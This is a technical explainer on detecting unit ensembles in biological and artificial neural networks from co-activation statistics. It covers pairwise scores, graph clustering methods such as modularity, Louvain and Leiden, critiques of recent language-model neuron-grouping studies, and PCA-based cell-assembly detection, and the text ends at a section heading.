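# Finding unit ensembles in neural networks from co-activation statistics

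## What unit ensembles are and how co-activation is measured

A unit ensemble is a group of elements in a biological or artificial neural network that tend to be active on the same inputs and may therefore perform some function together. Researchers look for these groups because brains and large language models contain too many elements to study one by one, and many elements are hard to interpret on their own. They usually start by measuring co-activation, which means recording many elements over many inputs and finding which ones are active together more often than expected by chance. These recordings alone cannot show whether the elements actually function as a group.

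The idea of a unit ensemble comes from neuroscience. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, proposed that frequent repetition of a stimulus slowly builds a "cell-assembly", a diffuse set of brain cells that can act for a short time as a closed system. Hebb wanted to explain why patients could lose a large part of the cortex to surgery and still do well on intelligence tests (one woman had an IQ of 115 after losing the entire right half). This fits badly with any theory that ties a concept to one cell or one pathway. In Hebb's theory, no single cell is essential to any habit or perception. Hebb proposed that when cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some growth or metabolic process changes the junction between them and makes A better at firing B. Cells that a stimulus keeps activating together should therefore come to excite one another, until activity in some of them sets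 off the rest.

The same question arises for artificial networks, but Hebb's mechanism does not apply. Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each connection to reduce the error in the output, and joint activity does not by itself strengthen connections. Two neurons in the same layer of a language model usually have no direct connection. They may be active together because they contribute to one computation, or only because the things they respond to appear in the same texts. Co-activation in a language model is therefore evidence, sometimes misleading, that neurons work together, rather than a cause of their working together as it was for Hebb.

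### Units and the activation matrix

A unit is any single element whose activity someone records, such as a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or a dictionary feature. A dictionary feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, has learned to detect. An ensemble is a set of units that some method groups together. Neuroscientists have not agreed on a stricter definition. According to Carrillo-Reid and Calderon (2022), in *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, definitions depend on the recording technique: researchers who use electrodes emphasize synchronous firing, those who image calcium signals emphasize shared responses to a stimulus or movement, and theorists describe attractor points in a dynamical system.

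The methods all start from an activation matrix, a table with one row per unit and one column per input, token or time bin. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a language model reads and writes text.) *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* (Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues, 2011) uses a version for brain recordings. Each entry is the number of spikes one neuron fired in one short time bin, and every row is then rescaled to mean zero and variance one so that busy and quiet neurons count equally. For calcium imaging, Carrillo-Reid and Calderon recommend a cruder table of ones and zeros that records only whether a neuron was active.

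Artificial neurons are awkward units for this analysis because of superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so each neuron serves several features. A neuron that helps to represent both French text and chemical formulas, for example, will be active with other French neurons on some tokens and with chemistry neurons on others. Any method that assigns each neuron to exactly one group must misrepresent such a neuron. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, instead use dictionary features, which in practice tend to be active in more consistent contexts than neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use the model's own neurons and look for the behaviours that small groups of them support. Brain recordings pose a similar difficulty. The cell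 assemblies that Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues detected in recordings from the cortex and hippocampus of awake rats typically shared neurons.

### Scoring a pair of units

Nearly everything else rests on a score for two units at a time. If the activity is graded, the oldest score is the covariance. Write xₜ and yₜ for the activity of the two units in column t, x̄ and ȳ for their averages, and N for the number of columns:

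cov(x, y) = (1/N) Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ)

The covariance is positive when the units rise above their averages together. It also grows with the sheer size of the fluctuations, so a loud pair can outscore a tightly coupled quiet one. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes that problem and gives the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = cov(x, y) / √(cov(x, x) · cov(y, y))

With a table of ones and zeros, four counts hold all the information about a pair. Let unit A be active on a tokens, unit B on b tokens, both together on c tokens, and let N be the total. If the units were independent, they would coincide on about ab/N tokens. The Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens with either unit active on which both are:

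J = c / (a + b − c)

The phi coefficient compares the joint count with what independence predicts, and is simply the Pearson correlation applied to ones and zeros:

φ = (cN − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b))

A z-score of the co-occurrence count expresses the same excess in standard deviations. One common form keeps a and b fixed and imagines scattering the active tokens of each unit at random:

z = (c − ab/N) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b) / (N²(N − 1)))

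This z equals φ times √(N − 1), so the two scores rank pairs identically on a given dataset. Only z grows with the size of the dataset.

Suppose A and B are each active on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and are active together on 300. If they were independent, the expected count would be 100. The Jaccard similarity is 300/1,700, or 0.18. For phi, the numerator is 300 × 10,000 − 1,000 × 1,000 = 2,000,000 and the denominator is 9,000,000, which gives 0.22. The standard deviation of the count under independence is 9, so an excess of 200 gives a z of about 22. The first row of the table shows this pair, and the other rows show how the scores can diverge.

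| Pair, on 10,000 tokens | Together | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Phi | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on 1,000 and 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 22 |
| Active on 9,000 and 9,000 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on 1,000 and 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Active on 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

The two units in the second row are unrelated, yet their Jaccard similarity is more than four times that of the pair with a real association, because both are active nearly all the time. The Dice coefficient, 2c/(a + b), and the overlap coefficient, c divided by the smaller of a and b, have the same fault, and both come to 0.90 here. A method that uses any of these scores will tend to group frequently active units into an ensemble whether or not they are related. Shilov and colleagues replace raw co-occurrence counts with a z-score for this reason, since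 neurons that matter on many prompts will often coincide even without any specific relationship. By contrast, the simple matching coefficient overrates rarely active units because it counts joint inactivity as agreement. Two independent units that are each active on only 100 of the 10,000 tokens score 0.98 on it.

Phi and z correct the worst of this, but both still depend on firing rates. In the third row, B is never active without A, which is the strongest association two units with those rates can have, yet phi is only 0.30. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* shows that the correlation coefficient between two spike trains cannot reach 1, even under perfect synchrony, unless both neurons fire equally often. In its simulations, the coefficient fell steeply as the gap between the two firing rates widened from 2.5 to 110 spikes per second, even though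 the injected rate of coincidences stayed fixed. One remedy is to divide the coefficient by the largest value that the two rates allow, which would turn the 0.30 into 1.

Another remedy, for spike times, is the spike-time tiling coefficient. *Acute DOI exposure drives cortical hyperexcitability and functional network remodeling* adds it as a check on the Pearson correlation, which becomes unreliable when firing rates differ sharply between experimental conditions. For neurons A and B and a short window around each spike, the formula is

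STTC = ½ [(P_A − T_B)/(1 − P_A T_B) + (P_B − T_A)/(1 − P_B T_A)]

where P_A is the share of A's spikes that fall close to a spike of B, T_B is the share of the whole recording that lies close to a spike of B, and P_B and T_A are the same quantities with the neurons exchanged. If A's spikes land near B's no more often than B's coverage of the recording predicts, the score is zero, whatever the rates.

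The last row of the table shows a weakness specific to z. If two units are each active on ten tokens, a single co-occurrence gives them a z of nearly 10. Shilov and colleagues therefore require both a z of at least 8 and at least five co-occurrences before they link two neurons. A high z means that chance is a poor explanation for the co-activation, but in a large dataset the association can still be weak. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts in their discovery run, where a z of 8 corresponds to a phi of about 0.0025 by the formula above.

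Even a perfect correction for firing rates doesn't remove co-activation that arises because two units are active in the same kind of context. Suppose a tenth of all tokens are computer code, and two units are active only on code, each on a random half of it. The units are independent within the code, but their phi across the whole dataset is 0.47, double that of the pair in the first row. This excess over what the overall rates predict can be called genuine co-activation or an artefact of mixing two kinds of text, depending on what "chance" is supposed to include. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* (Pompili, Todorova and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in sleeping rats, whose neurons become more and less active together with the rhythms of sleep. Its control randomly reassigned individual spikes among the neurons,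 which kept the rhythms but scrambled the combinations of neurons that fired together. Almost no groups remained, so the rhythms alone could not have produced the groups in the real data.

### What counts as "together", and what counts as "active"

Every number above depends on how many tokens each column covers. Suppose one unit is active on opening brackets and another on closing brackets. They are never active on the same token, so if each column is a single token, their phi is slightly negative. If each column is a block of several hundred tokens, they are almost always active in the same blocks, and phi is close to 1. Both values are correct, because narrow columns identify units that are active at the same step of the computation and wide ones identify units that belong to the same kind of document. Li and colleagues wanted groups tied to types of text, so they counted two dictionary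 features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

Widening the window also makes the firing-rate problem worse. A unit that is active on a random 1% of tokens is active at least once in about 92% of 256-token blocks. Two such units that are independent have a Jaccard similarity of 0.005 over tokens and 0.86 over blocks, while their phi is zero in both cases. Using a score that accounts for firing rates is therefore much more important when working with blocks.

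In brains the window is a stretch of time, and the widths used differ by a factor of more than 100. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* reports correlations for bins of 200 milliseconds and repeats the analysis with bins from 10 milliseconds to 5 seconds. Pompili and colleagues have evidence about which width matters to the brain. They compared how a downstream neuron responded to one spike from each of two members of a group and to two spikes from the same member. Spikes from different members had the larger effect only when they fell within about 25 milliseconds of each other. A one-second bin would also count spikes much further apart than that. *Factors Influencing the Estimates of Correlation between Motor Unit Activities in Humans* found that the measured correlation between the cells that drive muscle fibres depended on how fast they fired, but that this dependence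 tended to vanish with the longest filters. The Jaccard similarity over blocks of text behaves in roughly the opposite way, so a rule of thumb for one measure may not hold for another.

The threshold for "active" matters just as much. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon warn that a high threshold leaves so little activity that an experiment needs more trials to find anything, while a low one lets in spurious correlations. The threshold also changes a pair's score even when the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose the graded activity of two units follows a two-dimensional normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.5. If "active" means above the median, phi is 0.33. If it means in the top 1%, phi is 0.12. Li and colleagues count a dictionary feature as active when its coefficient exceeds 1. Shilov and colleagues use attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each neuron influenced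 the model's prediction, rather than thresholding activity. They keep the top five neurons in each layer for each prompt, so "together" in their work means influential together. Figures from studies with different windows and thresholds are not comparable, even when the formula is the same.

### From pairs to groups, and two tests

A table of pairwise scores is not yet an ensemble. Three families of methods get from activity to groups:

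- Graph clustering treats units as nodes and co-activation as the strength of the links between them, then searches for densely linked communities, often by maximising a modularity score that compares the links inside each group with what the nodes' total link weights alone would predict.
- Cell-assembly detection, from neuroscience, looks for combinations of neurons that recur across a recording more often than independent neurons would produce.
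- Dictionary learning trains a sparse autoencoder to rebuild a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, so that each direction can itself mark out a group of neurons.

All three will return groups from almost any data, which is why a proposed ensemble has to face two tests.

One test of an ensemble is whether the same group turns up again. Pompili and colleagues split each recording into two halves, detected groups separately in each, and found that 99% of the groups in one half had a significantly correlated counterpart in the other. This is a mild test because both halves came from the same neurons in the same session. More demanding tests for an artificial network involve changing the dataset, the method's settings, or the random seed used for training.

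Another test of an ensemble is whether changing it changes what the network does. Pompili and colleagues call their groups only "candidate" assemblies until they can show an effect on other neurons. Nobody can yet silence a chosen assembly at the right millisecond, so they had to infer that effect from the timing of downstream spikes and from how learning changed the effect. Stimulation is easier. In experiments that Carrillo-Reid and Calderon review, activating 10 to 30 selected neurons in a mouse with light was enough to recruit a larger ensemble and bring out a learned behaviour. They regard this as the strongest available proof, provided that activating a different ensemble does not bring out the same behaviour.

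Artificial networks allow the silencing that brains do not. Ablation means setting chosen units to zero, or to some other fixed value, and running the network again. For a language model the natural thing to compare is the prediction of the next token, which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution Q has moved from the original P:

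KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln (P(w) / Q(w))

with the sum over all tokens w. It is zero when nothing has changed. If a model gave two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and ablation makes them equal, the divergence is 0.37; if ablation swaps them, it is 1.76. Shilov and colleagues ablated six neurons that their method had grouped, on prompts ending in the article "an", and the median divergence was 4.99. Six randomly selected neurons left most predictions almost untouched. The comparison with random neurons is essential, because a KL divergence has no natural threshold above which an effect counts as large.

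A group of units can pass the co-activation test or the ablation test without passing the other. Units that merely respond to the same kind of text will activate together across many samples, but ablating them may not change the output. Ablating a random group of individually important units will do a lot of damage even if they have no function in common.

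## Clustering a graph of co-active units

Graph clustering groups units in four steps. The researcher scores every pair of units, discards the weak scores, divides the resulting graph into communities, and sets the number of communities or their maximum size. Scientists use the same steps on genes, stock prices and friendships, so most of the evidence about how the method fails comes from outside neural networks.

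### Building the graph

The scores for all pairs of units form a square table called the similarity matrix, which supplies the link weights of the graph. The matrix grows quickly with the number of units. For 10,000 neurons it covers about 50 million pairs, some of which will score high by chance. Among 10,000 independent neurons with normally distributed activity, recorded on 1,000 tokens, about 1,600 pairs would have a correlation above 0.126. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, warn that the whole matrix is unreliable unless there are many more samples than units, because there is too little data to estimate so many correlations.

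Removing weak links gets rid of much of this noise and makes the graph small enough to handle. Most researchers keep only the links above some threshold, but Masuda and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this. The results often depend on the threshold, and there is no agreed way to choose it. A threshold also cannot reliably tell direct links from indirect ones. In their example, two nodes that don't interact have a correlation of 0.4 because both interact with a third node, with which they have correlations of 0.7 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 correctly removes the link between the two, but it would also remove direct links with correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 elsewhere in the same data. Some researchers also set every remaining link to 1. This discards the differences between strong and moderate links, and even random data then produces graphs with many triangles, which look like small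 communities.

An alternative is to link each unit to the k units most similar to it. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, recommends this as the first choice because it is less sensitive to poorly chosen parameters than the other constructions. Its drawback for finding ensembles is that it links every unit to k others, even units that are not meaningfully co-active with any.

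### The modularity score

A good division of a graph should have many links inside communities and few between them. Counting links is not enough, since putting every node in one community leaves no links between communities at all. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, therefore compares the number of links inside communities with the number expected by chance. The modularity score is

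Q = Σ_c [ l_c/L − (d_c/2L)² ]

where l_c is the number of links inside community c, L is the number of links in the whole graph, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of the community's nodes (a node's degree is its number of links). The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community. The second is the share that would fall there if the links were placed at random while every node kept its degree.

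Take two triangles joined by one link, which makes six nodes and seven links. Each triangle has three internal links, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², and the total is

Q = 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.36

Other divisions of the same graph have a lower Q. Moving the node at one end of the connecting link into the other triangle's group lowers Q to 0.12. Putting all six nodes in one group gives exactly 0, and putting each node in its own group gives −0.17. For a graph with weighted links, sums of weights replace the counts.

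A high Q by itself is weak evidence of real communities. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy mention the common rule that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates real communities, but they point out that random graphs can reach very high values. Q should therefore be compared with the best Q obtainable from a randomised version of the same graph.

When the links are correlations, the chance term in Q is unsuitable because it is calculated as if link weight could be rearranged freely among the nodes. Correlations constrain one another. If A correlates strongly enough with B and B with C, then A and C must correlate too. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) redefines modularity with a null model made for correlations. The choice of null model can determine whether any communities are found. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the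 node strength* (2018) applied modularity maximisation to some matrices that reproduced only each node's total correlation and were otherwise as random as possible. The method still found "significant" communities in all of them with one null model, while with another it found no significant communities in any of five real datasets.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the highest Q is NP-hard, so researchers rely on approximations. Spectral clustering starts from a different question that linear algebra can answer directly. Suppose each node i gets a number f_i, and each link charges a cost for the difference between the numbers at its two ends:

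cost = ½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

where w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j. Giving every node the same number costs nothing, but it says nothing about the graph either. If the graph consists of two disconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number and the cost is still zero. If a few weak links connect the pieces, the cost is small. The cheapest assignments of numbers therefore reveal the groups.

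These assignments are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W is the matrix of link weights and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. For an eigenvector of length one, the eigenvalue equals the cost. In the graph of two triangles, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is the constant assignment. The next eigenvalue is 0.44, with eigenvector (0.46, 0.46, 0.26, −0.26, −0.46, −0.46). The signs separate the triangles, and the two nodes joined by the connecting link have the values closest to zero.

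To find k groups, the algorithm computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses their entries to place each unit as a point in k-dimensional space. It then runs k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. The eigenvalues can also help in choosing k. In the example they are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, and the jump after the second suggests two groups. Von Luxburg shows that this rule works when the groups are distinct, but that the jump disappears when they are noisy or overlap.

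Co-activation graphs often contain a few units with far more links than the rest, which makes the choice of Laplacian matter. Clustering with the unnormalized Laplacian can split off single nodes as "groups". Von Luxburg recommends I − D⁻¹W, which corrects for degree. She also warns that the results can be quite sensitive to how the graph was built, and that there is no theory to guide that choice.

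Newman applies the same idea to modularity. His matrix has entries A_ij − k_i k_j/2m, the actual number of links between nodes i and j minus the expected number, where k_i is the degree of node i and m is the total number of links. The signs of the entries in the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue divide the nodes into two groups, and repeating the procedure within each group can divide them further. If the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, no division has positive modularity, and the algorithm leaves the graph whole. Few clustering methods can report that a graph has no groups. Later sections cover studies that apply spectral clustering to dictionary features and studies that lesion spectral clusters of neurons to see what they do.

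### Louvain and Leiden

Most work on large graphs uses the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It starts with every node in its own community and then alternates between two phases:

1. It goes through the nodes one at a time and moves each to the neighbouring community that raises Q the most, if any move raises it. It keeps going round until no single move helps.
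2. It merges each community into one node, adds up the link weights between communities, and returns to the first phase with this smaller graph.

The algorithm stops when Q no longer rises. It is fast because the change in Q from moving a node depends only on the node's own links and the total degree of each community it might join. In 2008 it divided a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes, so two runs on the same data can produce different communities.

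Louvain can also produce disconnected communities, a defect that went largely unnoticed for a decade. This can happen when a node that holds its community together moves to another one because the move raises Q. The nodes left behind may then be connected only through other communities, yet moving any one of them alone may not raise Q. Once the algorithm has merged them into one node, it can't separate them. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 25% of the communities in its experiments were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Running Louvain again from its own result made this worse, even though Q went up. In a co-activation graph, a disconnected community would be an "ensemble" made of two sets of units with no co-activation between them.

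Their Leiden algorithm adds a step between the two phases. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those that are well connected to the community, so a community can break into several parts. These parts become the nodes of the smaller graph, so the algorithm can later move them separately. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected, and it runs faster than Louvain because it revisits only nodes whose neighbourhood has changed. Shilov and colleagues used it on the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

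### The resolution limit and the Constant Potts Model

Even an algorithm that always finds the highest modularity, Q, can merge small communities that are clearly distinct. In a large graph, the number of links expected by chance between two small communities can be less than one. A single link between them is then more than expected, so merging them raises Q. Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with 30 cliques of five nodes each, where every node in a clique is linked to every other. The cliques form a ring, with one link between neighbouring cliques. The obvious division into 30 cliques has a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888.

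They show that this can happen to any two communities that each have fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, even if both are cliques and only one link connects them. In a graph with a million links, the limit is about 700 internal links, as many as in a clique of 38 units. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues ablated could have at most 15 links among themselves, so modularity would be a poor tool for finding such a group in a large graph. Much larger communities can also disappear if they have more links to the outside.

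Blondel and colleagues thought Louvain might largely escape the resolution limit because its first pass moves single nodes and finds the 30 cliques. But later passes merge them. In a retrospective on the algorithm, also titled *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) say that Louvain inherits the limit.

One fix is to multiply the chance term in Q by a resolution parameter γ. Raising γ gives more, smaller communities. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that a low γ merges small communities and a high γ splits large ones. When the true communities vary widely in size, no value of γ avoids both errors, even if the communities are pronounced and other methods find them easily.

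The Constant Potts Model removes the chance term altogether. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proposed it in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. In its current form, the quantity to maximise is

H = Σ_c [ e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ]

where e_c is the number of links inside community c and n_c is its number of nodes. Every pair of nodes inside a community now costs γ, and every link earns 1. The parameter is a threshold on density, meaning the share of possible links that exist: communities should be denser than γ inside, and the links between them should be sparser than γ. In the example of two triangles, one of the nine possible links between the triangles exists. The triangles therefore stay apart if γ is above 1/9 and merge if it is below. For the ring of five-node cliques the dividing value is 1/25, whether the ring has 30 cliques or 30,000. The size of the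 graph no longer matters.

Traag and colleagues call a method "resolution-limit-free" if clustering any subset of its optimal communities on their own leaves those communities optimal. The Constant Potts Model meets this definition, but modularity does not at any γ. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) objects that the definition does not fully address the original complaint that obvious communities go missing. A single density threshold can still miss them. Suppose that 40% of the possible links between two ensembles are present, but only 30% of those inside a third, looser ensemble. Separating the first two requires a γ above 0.4, which breaks up the third.

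The Constant Potts Model also lacks modularity's correction for nodes with many links, so the similarity score has to account for firing rates.

### Choosing the number or size of groups

Each of these methods has a setting that controls how fine the division is (k in spectral clustering, γ in modularity and the Constant Potts Model), and the data rarely determine its value. In *Revealing cell assemblies at multiple levels of granularity*, Billeh, Schaub and colleagues (2014) avoid choosing a value in advance. They model a random walk on a graph of biological neurons and look for communities in which the walker tends to stay for a given duration. Longer durations give fewer, larger communities. They scan the whole range of durations, run Louvain 100 to 500 times at each one, and trust a division if it persists over a long stretch of durations and the repeated runs give similar results. On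 recordings from mouse and salamander retinas, the resulting groups corresponded to known cell types.

This procedure can accept more than one division of the same data. In a graph of small triangles arranged into larger triangles, it finds both levels. This is useful if ensembles are nested, as they may well be in a language model, where neurons that respond to Python could belong to a larger group that responds to computer code. But agreement between runs shows only that the algorithm finds the same optimum each time, not whether the graph would change with new data.

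### What a partition assumes

All of these methods produce a partition, in which every unit belongs to exactly one group. Blondel and colleagues note that partitions are easier to interpret than overlapping groups and have fewer parameters to estimate. But limiting each unit to one group is a serious drawback for neurons in superposition, which serve several features at once.

The smallest example has five units. A and B work with S on one function, and C and D work with S on another, so the graph is two triangles that share a corner. Two partitions tie for the highest modularity (Q = 0.11), one that groups S with A and B and one that groups S with C and D. The order in which Louvain visits the nodes may decide which one it returns. If S is grouped with A and B, ablating that group also damages the second function, and ablating C and D leaves part of the second function in place. Both experiments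 would give a misleading picture of what the groups do.

Suppose two functions each use four units, two of which they share, and every pair of units with a common function is linked. The partition with the highest modularity then puts one shared unit in each group, although the two have identical roles. The leading eigenvector of Newman's modularity matrix can help identify shared units. Newman treats nodes with entries near zero as borderline cases, and the entry for S in the five-unit example is exactly zero. Keeping only the signs of the entries discards this information.

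Building the graph also assumes that pairs of units contain all the relevant information. Suppose A and B are active together in one kind of context, B and C in a second, and A and C in a third. If each kind makes up a tenth of the tokens and all three units are silent on the rest, every pair has a phi of 0.375. The graph shows a triangle, although the three units are never active together. The graph can also miss a dependence among three units. Suppose A and B are each active on a random half of the tokens, independently of each other, and C is active whenever exactly one of them is. Every pair is then independent, so the graph has no links, even though any two of the units determine the third.

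### Grouping the neurons of language models

The first well-known use of co-activation graphs on transformers had a practical aim. *MoEfication* (2021) divides the neurons of a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, into groups called experts. A model can then save work by computing only the few experts that an input needs. The link between neurons n and m has the weight

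co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x)

where h is a neuron's activation and the sum covers the inputs x on which both neurons are positive. A standard graph-partitioning algorithm then looks for groups with strong internal links. The paper also tries an alternative that ignores activity and clusters the neurons by their input weights.

The link weight is not corrected for chance, but that matters less for saving computation than for finding functional groups. Newman distinguishes graph partitioning, which splits a network into a given number of parts whether or not it has natural divisions, from community detection, which tests whether such divisions exist. *MoEfication* needed only partitioning. Two later papers, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) and *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), used inputs that call for different abilities and found neurons responsible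 for each, but the sets of neurons overlapped considerably.

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) selected neurons by their effect before clustering them. They ablated neurons one at a time in the last layer of several small models to find those that strongly influence the prediction of rare words, then clustered these using one minus the absolute correlation as the distance. They conclude that the neurons form a coordinated subnetwork, citing an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between their activations, against 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations in their appendix are only 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large the influential neurons are no more correlated than random ones. The two measures may differ because cosine similarity does not subtract each neuron's average, so two neurons with steady activity look similar. Neurons that raise the probability of rare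 words also correlate slightly with neurons that lower it, so a cluster based on activity can contain neurons with opposite effects.

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons and inputs at the same time instead of clustering a graph. Each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are active. This avoids computing a score for every pair of neurons, which would be about 140 billion scores for the largest model in the study. The texts also make each group of neurons easier to interpret.

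They used three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 8,400 texts, 1,200 from each of seven categories such as coding, mathematics and translation. For each neuron and text, they averaged the size of the activation over all tokens and then rescaled each neuron's values across texts. "Together" therefore means active in the same text, which is a very wide window. The objective is a product:

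objective = (mean activation inside modules) × (balance score)

The mean covers every pair of a neuron and a text in the same module. The balance score is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. The score falls sharply if even one module is tiny. Without the balance score, the best solution could be one huge module and many trivial ones.

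Their algorithm, IterD, starts from a rough clustering, such as one from k-means. It holds the groups of texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest objective. Then it holds the neuron modules fixed and does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves. Like Louvain, it makes the best available move each time and may stop at a local optimum.

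Yu and colleagues compare IterD with five standard methods, including k-means and two kinds of spectral clustering, and one of their two main comparisons scores every method on IterD's own objective. IterD wins everywhere, which is unsurprising because none of the others tries to maximise that objective. Most of its lead over k-means comes from balance:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean activation | Balance (millions) | Objective (millions) |
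|---|---|---|---|
| 10 modules, k-means | 0.64 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| 10 modules, spectral co-clustering | 0.52 | 32.3 | 16.9 |
| 10 modules, IterD | 0.70 | 35.9 | 25.2 |
| 20 modules, k-means | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 modules, IterD | 1.01 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

With 20 modules, IterD's objective is more than 20 times that of k-means, but its mean activation is only 12% higher. The balance score also strongly rewards modules of equal size. The 7-billion-parameter model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, and with 7,000 texts and ten modules the balance score cannot exceed about 37 million. IterD reached 35.9 million, so its modules are nearly equal in size, with roughly 50,000 neurons each. There is no reason to expect a model's real functions to use equal numbers of neurons, and an ensemble of six neurons could never appear as its own module.

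The other main comparison is more independent. Yu and colleagues computed each module's average activation on each text and trained a linear classifier to predict the text's category from these averages. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right on 75.4% of held-out texts using IterD's modules, 73.4% using the best alternative (a variant of k-means) and 61.4% using ordinary spectral clustering. With 20 modules, IterD's lead over the best alternative was again about two percentage points. The gains are modest, and Yu and colleagues did not test random groups of neurons, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on clustering. The dataset also favours clean modules, because it contains only texts that fit exactly one category.

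The word "decoupled" in the title calls for the same caution, because IterD finds separate sets of neurons by allowing each neuron only one module. Earlier work found overlapping sets. Yu and colleagues present this restriction as a simplification that captures a neuron's primary function, and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. They named each module by giving another language model the texts that activate it most and asking what those texts have in common. A module called "Algorithmic Programming" is therefore a group of neurons that are active on programming problems. Yu and colleagues did not ablate any modules, so they have not tested whether the model needs those neurons to solve such problems.

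## Cell-assembly detection in neuroscience

Neuroscientists need methods that let a cell belong to several assemblies, because most cells in the cortex and hippocampus probably do. Their standard method gives every cell a weight in every assembly instead of dividing the cells into separate groups. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which activity varies most, then independent component analysis (ICA) to rotate those directions until each one corresponds to a single assembly. Several groups have recently applied ICA to language models.

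### Counting the assemblies

The method starts from the activation matrix of spike counts, with each cell's counts rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Correlating every pair of rows gives an n × n correlation matrix for n cells. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues used bins of 30 milliseconds, about the longest time over which a cell in the waking cortex adds up its inputs.

PCA computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of this matrix. Each eigenvector gives every cell a weight, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum of the cells' activity. The eigenvalues always average 1, because every cell has a variance of 1. If the cells were independent and the recording endless, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1. In a recording of B bins, chance correlations spread them out, but for independent cells nearly all of them stay between the two Marchenko–Pastur bounds:

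(1 − √(n/B))² and (1 + √(n/B))²

An eigenvalue above the upper bound indicates that some cells are more correlated than expected by chance. The number of such eigenvalues is the estimated number of assemblies.

With 100 cells and 10,000 bins, the bounds are 0.81 and 1.21. Suppose five of the cells have pairwise correlations of 0.1 and the other 95 are independent. The equally weighted sum of the five has a variance of 1 + 4(0.1) = 1.4, which is above the upper bound, so the method detects them. In general, k cells with pairwise correlations of r produce an eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)r.

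Noise pushes the measured eigenvalue a little higher, from 1.4 to about 1.44 in this example. As a result, the true eigenvalue only has to exceed 1 + √(n/B), or 1.1 here, for the measured one to stand out. An assembly is therefore detectable in a large recording if

(k − 1)r > √(n/B)

PCA can therefore detect a large group of weakly correlated cells that pairwise tests would miss, but it can also miss a correlated pair that they would find. Forty cells with pairwise correlations of only 0.01 have an eigenvalue of 1.39 and are easy to detect with PCA, even though each correlation is no larger than its sampling error. PCA misses two cells with a correlation of 0.05, because their eigenvalue is only 1.05, but a pairwise test would find them because the correlation is five times its sampling error.

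Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues checked the assembly count on simulated recordings of 40 cells that averaged one spike per bin. The assemblies had four cells each and were active in 0.5% of 8,000 bins. The count was right if the cells fired at least five spikes per active bin, and too low if they fired fewer. The bounds also require more bins than cells.

They also propose that the number of eigenvalues above the upper bound or below the lower one equals the number of cells in assemblies. This works only for strong correlations. In the five-cell example, the group's other four eigenvalues are 0.9, which is inside the bounds, so the rule would give one cell instead of five.

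### Why PCA mixes assemblies

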